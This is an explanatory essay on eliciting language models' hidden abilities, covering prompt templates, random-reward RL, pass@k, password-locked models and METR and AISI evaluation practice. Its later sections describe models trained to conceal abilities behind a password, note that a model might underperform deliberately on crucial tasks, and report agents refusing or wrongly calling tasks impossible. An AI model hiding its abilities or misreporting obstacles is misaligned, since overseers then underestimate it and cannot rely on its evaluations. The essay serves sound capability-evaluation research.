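In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave two untrained Qwen models the same mathematics problems in different prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds a question. The averages in the table cover five tests.

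| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

A group that trained the larger model with DeepSeek-R1's template would start from a score of zero and could count the first 38 points it gained as learning. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template can destroy an ability that the training then rebuilds. They suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions followed directly by answers. But the Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer a question when it was in a template, so no single prompt is a fair starting point for every model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that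 the template also makes a large difference to Qwen2.5-32B-Base.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and compared the scores they reported for models before training with the developers' figures and with standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly measured. Likely causes of the low starting scores include unsuitable formats, poor extraction of answers, the wrong temperature and short token limits. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen's official figures use solved examples in the prompt and some of the papers did not. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found that many recent claims of better reasoning did not hold up under careful re-evaluation.

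### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising claims came from training in which the rewards were unrelated to the answers. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution receives a reward R. The software then computes an advantage for each solution:

advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

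Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If a coin toss decides each reward, training is as likely to reinforce a wrong solution as a right one.

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with about 29 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing Qwen's template raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 18 points without any training, so a gain of 21 points doesn't necessarily mean the model learned any new mathematics.

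One explanation is that the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO clips each update, which limits how far it can change a probability. Shao and colleagues argued that this clipping favours common habits, which for Qwen include reasoning in the style of computer code. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action the original model preferred, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, behaved as expected. Another group, whose work is reviewed in *Checking the Checkers*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability.

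The gains may also come from memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, the training would reveal answers the model already held, but not an ability to solve new problems.

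In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems instead of using published ones. They used versions of OLMo 2 7B that its developers had saved during training. Two of these versions both scored 3.5% on the new problems, but their equal scores hid a large difference in what further training could bring out. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

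Mao and colleagues then compared a version of the model from the end of general pre-training with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to use more specialised data. They trained both versions on the same solutions with the same random rewards, running each combination 16 times.

| Version that wrote the solutions | Version that trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
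|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of solutions, so the difference must come from the model. The average gains are much smaller than those of the best runs, so most runs with random rewards did not bring out much ability. Picking the best run also requires the answer key, so the 80% score depends partly on feedback about correctness. But choosing one run out of 16 supplies at most four bits of information, far too few to teach arithmetic. The best run is therefore good evidence that the later version was already close to being able to solve these problems.

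In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they made the whole prompt random, every measured score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions, so the training more likely strengthened useful habits, such as writing out the working or ending with an answer in the required form.

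### Replacing a few tokens

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) changed a model's text during generation without changing its weights. They compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-0.6B-Base with those of Qwen3-8B, a much larger reasoning model. Where these probabilities differed sharply, the larger model generated one token, and then the small model continued. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

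| Who wrote the solution | Tokens from the larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model | none | 13.0% |
| Small model, with random tokens replaced | 25% | 26.4% |
| Small model, with the first tokens replaced | 25% | 25.7% |
| Small model, with tokens replaced at disagreements | about 4% | 29.1% |
| Small model, with tokens replaced at disagreements | about 13% | 52.4% |
| Small model's own reasoning version | none | 43.4% |
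| Larger reasoning model | all | 78.1% |

Which tokens were replaced mattered more than how many. Words about planning, such as those that begin a check of an earlier step, made up 1.9% of the small model's classified tokens but 33.3% of the replacements. The small model still wrote most of the calculations, which suggests that it could carry out many steps but often chose the wrong ones.

Replacing some of a small model's tokens with a larger model's gives weaker evidence of an existing ability than a tiny change to the weights does, because the larger model gives new help with every problem. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, the choice of which 40 to replace can alone convey about 240 bits. The 13 numbers in Morris and colleagues' weight change hold 208 bits in total and are the same for every problem. With 13% of its tokens replaced, the small model also did better than its own reasoning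 version, and some of that improvement must come from the larger model.

### Success in many attempts

Repeated sampling asks whether a model can ever produce a right answer, without changing its weights or its text. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

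A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. To estimate pass@k from n attempts of which c were right, evaluators usually calculate the chance that a random group of k would include a right one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of ten attempts is right, pass@5 is 50%.

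Random guessing can also succeed given enough attempts. Ten guesses at a question with four options have a 94% chance of including the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Pass@k is much better evidence on tasks where guessing almost never works, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests.

A low pass@k doesn't prove that an ability is missing either. A model that succeeds 3% of the time can still fail a hundred times in a row, and for some of the factual questions discussed earlier, a probe picked out a right answer that didn't appear in 1,000 samples. Repeated sampling is also useful in practice only to someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

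Which of two models scores higher on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can depend on k. Suppose a trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The trained model scores higher with one attempt, 50% to 30%, but the base model scores higher with ten, 97% to 50%. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, reported this kind of reversal in real models. Reinforcement learning improved results with few attempts, but the base models caught up or did better with many. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already write.

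The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's averages on four mathematics tests for one and eight attempts, from *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026).

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.2% | 49.6% |
| GRPO | 37.6% | 55.4% |
| GRPO with more varied first words | 43.8% | 59.7% |

Before GRPO training, the model solved more problems in eight attempts than it did in one attempt after training. Much of the gain in pass@1 could therefore come from making solutions it could already produce more probable. But training also raised pass@8, so it had not narrowed the range of problems the model could solve in eight attempts.

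Ordinary sampling may not explore much of what a model can write. Kim and No found that on GSM8K, Qwen's most probable first word had an average probability of 0.653, while the twentieth most probable averaged 0.000013. When they forced the model to begin with the twentieth most probable word, it still got 85.4% of the problems right, compared with 87.7% when it began with the most probable. Sampling several answers that all begin the same way is therefore a poor way to search for other solutions.

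The choice of measure also affects how large a recovery looks. Shen and colleagues report that replacing 4% of the tokens recovered 91% of the gap in pass@8 between the small base model and its reasoning version, but 53% of the gap in accuracy.

### Better sampling without training

A more careful way of sampling can improve a single answer without a checker. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) drew whole replies with probability proportional to P(reply)^α, with α above 1. This favours replies that are probable as a whole. A low temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, so it can miss these replies, as can greedy decoding.

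Suppose a model starts its reply with "Guess" with probability 0.6 and "Solve" with probability 0.4. "Guess" leads to ten equally likely replies, each with probability 0.06, while "Solve" leads to only one, with probability 0.4. Setting α = 2 squares the probability of each complete reply. The ten "Guess" replies then have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the "Solve" reply has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the sampler picks "Solve" 82% of the time. Squaring only the first token's probabilities gives weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so the sampler picks "Solve" 31% of the time.

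Because there are too many possible replies to weigh them all, Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites part of a reply and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep each change. On mathematics, programming and science tests, its results came close to those of reinforcement learning and sometimes exceeded them. The method needs much more computation for each answer, but it uses no answer key or stronger model, so it provides stronger evidence that the base models already had the ability than Shen and colleagues' experiment does.

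Other researchers have argued that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing abilities. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k counts right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which favours the base model when the number of attempts is large. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer training on more varied tasks solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. These results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' if short training mainly makes existing solutions more probable and longer training adds new ones. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the name of a training method whether it brought out an ability or taught it.

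### Models with a hidden ability

In all of these studies, nobody knows for certain what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when it had the password.

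The models were locked on programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. A choice among four options contains at most two bits of information, while a full solution shows in much more detail which behaviour the evaluator wants. Short answers are also easier for the model to memorise.

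When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the models ended up better than Llama 7B but well short of their hidden ability, however many solutions were used. An evaluator with only mediocre demonstrations could therefore underestimate a model that is better than the people or models that wrote them.

Demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a kind of problem that the researchers had never locked worked poorly as a way to unlock the rest.

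Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models using only scores for the models' own answers. They used expert iteration, in which the model answers 640 problems, the researchers train it on the 64 best answers, and the cycle repeats. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there was little to reward. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 to check for this problem before starting reinforcement learning.

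In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant lock with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the hidden states behind the answers it is meant to prevent. They compared fine-tuning with better prompts and with activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the new lock. Their results also suggest that combining methods works better than using one alone.

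These experiments show that the task affects which methods work. A few words in the prompt may be enough to change which letter a model chooses, whereas a program requires hundreds of tokens that must fit together. An evaluator who elicited a model's multiple-choice ability by prompting could still miss its ability to write code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access it requires.

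### Whether locks resemble natural gaps

A password lock is a simple rule with two outcomes, while natural gaps often have other causes, so a lock may be harder to undo than some natural gaps and easier than others. The small model that answered YES to every logical conclusion had a misplaced threshold, and moving it meant changing only one number. But if a model needs hundreds of tokens to work out a proof, unlocking would not let it write the proof in its first token.

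Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons to think their locks are unusually easy to undo. They trained the strong behaviour directly, which may make it more prominent in the model than an ability that no one has trained for. The weak answers also came from a model trained to imitate the strong one, so they still contained some successes for reinforcement learning to reward, whereas a model with a natural gap might never produce any.

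Most of the locks were also added to models that already had the ability. To test whether this timing matters, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits. Some learned the task before they were locked, while others were trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent. The number of demonstrations was still small, but these transformers had only 18 million weights and the task was artificial.

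A locked model always has the hidden ability, so testing a method on it can show that the method misses abilities, but not that it teaches new ones. A method that taught the task from scratch would pass the same test. Detecting such a method requires models that lack the ability, such as the small Qwen models that gained little from 29 reasoning texts, or the early version of OLMo 2 that reached only 8.5% even with correct rewards.

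## How evaluators can tell a missing ability from an unexpressed one

An evaluator who sees a low score can try simpler checks before fine-tuning the model. These checks explain many low scores, and they give the model less outside help than fine-tuning does, so a gain is easier to interpret. The table lists eight checks, roughly in order of how much help they give.

| Check | Access needed | If the score rises | If it doesn't |
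|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the raw replies | Text | The software was missing right answers | The replies contain wrong answers or none, for reasons still unknown |
| 2. Loosen the format | Text | The required format was lowering the score | These formats are probably not the cause |
| 3. Check the scored position | Token probabilities | The software was reading the answer in the wrong place | The options are poorly ranked for some other reason |
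| 4. Refit the threshold | Token probabilities | The model ranks answers well but favours one of them | The margin holds little usable signal for this prompt |
| 5. Allow reasoning and more samples | Text | The model can reach the answer, but not at once or not every time | More steps of this kind don't help |
| 6. Add solved examples | Text | The model had misread the task, or learned it from the examples | Misreading the task is a less likely cause |
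| 7. Fine-tune, with a control | Fine-tuning | The ability was probably there, if the control gains little | This training doesn't bring the ability out |
| 8. Probe, with a text-only classifier | Internal states | The hidden states hold a signal, if the probe beats the classifier | This kind of probe finds no signal |

The first two checks can't teach the model anything about the task. Checks 4, 6, 7 and 8 usually rely on labelled answers, so the evaluator has to score the result on separate questions. In check 7, the control can be a weaker model that receives the same training. Solved examples show the model both the answer format and how to reach the answer, so an improvement could come from either. An evaluator can separate the two by trying examples from an unrelated task with the same answer format. If those help just as much, the model probably needed only the format.

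A model can have several faults at once, so a gain at one check isn't a reason to stop. Checks 4 and 8 together help distinguish miscalibration from misalignment. If both fail and written reasoning succeeds, the model can compute the answer but had not done so at the position the evaluator read. Failure at all eight checks is the best available evidence that the ability is missing, although it covers only the prompts, token limits and probes that the evaluator tried.

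### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. The scoring software finds 310 right answers and 310 wrong ones, and can't find an answer in the other 380 replies. It counts those as wrong and reports a score of 31%.

The right baseline for the model's score of 31% is 15.5%, which a model would score by guessing every answer and writing a readable reply 62% of the time. The usual 25% baseline for guessing, which makes 31% look only slightly better than chance, assumes that every reply is readable. This model was right in half of its readable replies. The evaluator can't assume that it was also right in half of the unreadable ones, because it may have written readable replies mainly to the easier questions. Its true score could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 380 unreadable replies is right, to 69%, if they all are.

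The evaluator first has someone who hasn't seen the answer key read the 380 replies. Suppose 300 of them state an answer that the software missed, for example by giving an option's text instead of its letter, and 170 of these are right. The other 80 contain no answer because the model refused or ran out of tokens. The evaluator then asks those 80 questions again with a higher token limit and no required format. This time 60 replies contain an answer, and 33 of those are right.

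| Stage | Right | Wrong | No answer found | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scoring | 310 | 310 | 380 | 31% to 69% |
| After reading the replies | 480 | 440 | 80 | 48% to 56% |
| After loosening the format | 513 | 467 | 20 | 51.3% to 53.3% |

The evaluator repeated only the questions without an answer, which is important because repeating the wrongly answered ones too, and keeping any right answers that turned up, would have rewarded lucky guesses. The final range leaves out sampling error, which for 1,000 questions is about three percentage points either way.

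The 69% limit applied to the original replies, and the model may be able to do better. Suppose written reasoning raises its score to 70%, and the evaluator then samples five more answers to each of the 300 questions it still gets wrong. Random guessing would produce at least one right answer for about 229 of those questions, or 76%. Requiring at least three right answers out of five is a better test, since random guessing would pass it only about 10% of the time. Removing the answer options would be better still, where the questions allow it.

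### What one success shows and what many failures show

One success can show that a model can do a task if guessing almost never works, the model hasn't memorised the answer and the evaluator's help didn't contain it. A working program can meet these conditions, but one correct answer to a four-option question can't, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

Failures only limit how often the model succeeds under the conditions of the test. If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its chance of success p on each attempt satisfies

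p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 failures, the chance of success could still be almost 3%. At that rate, someone who could make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success would almost certainly get one. The formula also doesn't cover attempts with a better prompt, more tokens or other tools.

One of these conditions is the number of tokens a model can use per task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, under different token limits. It estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled person would need for cybersecurity tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

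A low token limit affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrower cybersecurity challenges were solved only with limits of at least 10 million. The limit also affected the apparent rate of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

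Plotting the score against the token limit helps an evaluator interpret failures. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last. But on HealthBench's medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit on the model's ability, although a different prompt or tool could still raise it.

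### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

If fine-tuning teaches a model part of a task, the final score can still be a useful upper bound on the model's ability, because anyone who fine-tunes the model could teach it the same thing. But the score is much weaker evidence of what the model could do before fine-tuning. A safety evaluator may therefore accept some teaching, while a researcher studying an elicitation gap needs a control to measure how much the fine-tuning taught.

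Redwood Research sets out conditions under which fine-tuning gives a trustworthy bound on a model's ability. The first is that whatever lowers the model's score on the test must also lower its score on the training tasks, because otherwise training can't remove it. This condition is likely to hold if the evaluator has many similar tasks and splits them at random between training and test. If there are only ten varied tasks, with five used for training and five for testing, the cause of failure on one test task may never appear in training.

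The second condition is that training must reward better performance than the model has shown so far. Human demonstrations may not do this if the model could outperform the people who wrote them, or if its best strategy is unlike theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to copy an expert's method could make it worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it works only if graders can recognise good work and the model sometimes tries a good strategy.

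Third, the training has to work with the examples available. Removing a simple habit, such as refusing requests, usually takes few examples, but a complicated skill may take more demonstrations than an evaluator can collect. This kind of training may also fail to elicit some abilities, such as learning from experience over a month-long task, if the model acquired them by generalising from much shorter tasks. A model might underperform deliberately, possibly only on the tasks that matter most, which makes all of these conditions harder to check.

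Prompting alone can be enough if earlier training has removed the habits that lower the model's score. For example, if a developer trains a version of the model to comply with every request, and the training includes some dangerous requests, that version should rarely refuse in a dangerous-capability test. Prompting gives a weaker bound on the model's ability when the obstacle is specific to the test and did not appear in this training.

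Evaluators can test their methods on locked models, in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability. But researchers can only hide an ability they already know how to bring out, so success on these models doesn't show that a method would find an ability nobody has yet observed.

The bound also depends on who might use the model and when. Redwood Research compares a model's testers with the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than any lone attacker, but they can't reproduce years of work by everyone who might modify a model whose weights are public. The developer can repeat the tests as methods improve if the weights remain secure, but it can't withdraw the model after a worse result once the weights are public.

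Evaluators can add a safety margin to the measured score. METR (2024), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, roughly estimated how much agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 could improve with further work. Those models are too old for evaluators to use the results to set a margin for current ones.

### How evaluators sort and report failures

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) divides failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them.

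| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Breaking a simple format, refusing, receiving a prompt that a bug has cut short | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
| Real | Reasoning wrongly about a technical idea, losing track of earlier information | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then count any failures in the final test |
| Tradeoff | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks first |

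A habit should count as spurious only if an attentive person could notice and correct it without expert knowledge. It should also recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. A model that answers YES to everything also errs in one direction, which is why a single new threshold can help so much.

Under these guidelines, most of the 380 unreadable replies in the example would be spurious failures. METR allows evaluators to fix such failures and run the task again, or to count them as successes. Counting all 380 as successes would give 69%, which is reasonable as a cautious upper limit but is a poor estimate of accuracy. The two checks showed that the actual figure was close to 52%.

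METR also lists signs that something is wrong with an evaluation. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while some success on very hard tasks may mean that lucky guesses can work. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final ones suggests overfitting. METR recommends that evaluators declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that ideally a second team try to prove them wrong. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses, because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the kinds of failure behave as expected.

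METR's later practice follows the same outline. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the software that gives it tools and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, and check afterwards whether it had enough tokens and whether any of its successes came from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

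Reading transcripts can reveal why agents failed. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up readily on difficult tasks, saying in effect in about 30% of their messages that the task was impossible with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were told to use one every turn. None of these failures is good evidence that the model lacked the necessary skill. Some may reflect a real weakness, since an agent that gives up on hard tasks may be judging its chances correctly.

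AISI's elicitation protocol adds safeguards from ordinary experimental practice. Its researchers choose a baseline and a method of analysis, run a pilot study, and report negative as well as positive results. When evaluators claim that a model lacks an ability, readers need a record of the failed attempts to judge how hard the evaluators tried to elicit it.

Even good elicitation can't give an upper bound on a model's abilities if the test is too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information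 from Anthropic. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### What outside evaluators cannot check

Evaluators who can see only a model's text can run checks 1, 2, 5 and 6. Checking the scored position directly or refitting the threshold requires token probabilities, which some commercial models, such as gpt-5.5, don't provide. Companies can also withdraw this access, so evaluators should record what each service returned during the test.

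Repeated sampling can partly replace token probabilities, but it works badly when the logit margins are far from the threshold between YES and NO. Suppose the margin in favour of YES is 9 for a true statement and 7 for a false one. The model would answer NO about 0.01% of the time to the true statement and 0.09% of the time to the false one. With 1,000 samples of each, the evaluator would expect about 0.1 and 0.9 NO answers, which is too few to reveal the difference that the token probabilities would show directly.

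An evaluator who sees only the model's text output can instead ask it which of two statements is true, then repeat the question with the order reversed to check for a preference for the first or second statement. Choosing between statements removes the threshold between YES and NO, but it also changes the task because the model can now compare them. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the threshold was the original problem.

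Fine-tuning and probing require still more access. A forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that developers give outside evaluators a version of the model that complies with requests and runs without the public service's safety filters, and ideally let them fine-tune it too. Filters matter because, as AISI's transcripts show, one agent would have lost attempts to its provider's detector regardless of its ability. Without such access, an outside evaluator can report that a model failed under the public service's conditions, but can't rule out that a modified version would succeed.

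Evaluators may also have limited time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, for an assessment before the model's release. Visible reasoning can help evaluators understand why an attempt failed, but it doesn't reveal the model's margins or hidden states. METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which appeared in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

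Giving evaluators more access doesn't always let the public check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with extensive access could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

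### Best-case ability and reliability

An ability that appears only under a special read-out may not matter to the people who use the model. Someone asking a chat service for medical advice gets the written answer, even if a probe on the hidden states would have produced a better one. The same probe may matter to a company that holds the weights and can use it to correct answers. A security evaluator has to consider whether an attacker could also build such a probe. Evaluators should therefore choose read-outs that the people they are concerned with could use.

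The task also has to test the ability that the evaluator makes a claim about. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols. This result isn't direct evidence that the model can help someone work out why their own experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but an evaluator who wants to claim that the model can troubleshoot experiments needs to test that ability.

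Evaluators use elicitation to find the best a model can do, but many users need to know how often it will fail. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. With p = 0.9, pass@10 is almost 100%, but the chance of ten successes in a row is 35%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly and check the results, but a hospital that acts on every answer needs to know the chance that all of them are right.

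Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and for every group they succeeded at least once in four tries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

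Much of the best models' drop comes from the stricter measure, since four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which failures by advanced models would be surprising, so their results may not give the error rate for easy questions in general. But the results do show that a nearly perfect score on single attempts can hide failures that regular users would encounter.

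High reliability is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 299 successes in a row. The tasks and answer key also have to be almost free of errors, because if 1% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect model will score 99%. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting time horizons at 99% reliability. It would need many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

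An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the agent for those, even though its overall success rate was about half. More attempts would help with the mixed group. To find out whether the agent lacked the ability to do the tasks it always failed, an evaluator would have to change something other than the number of attempts.
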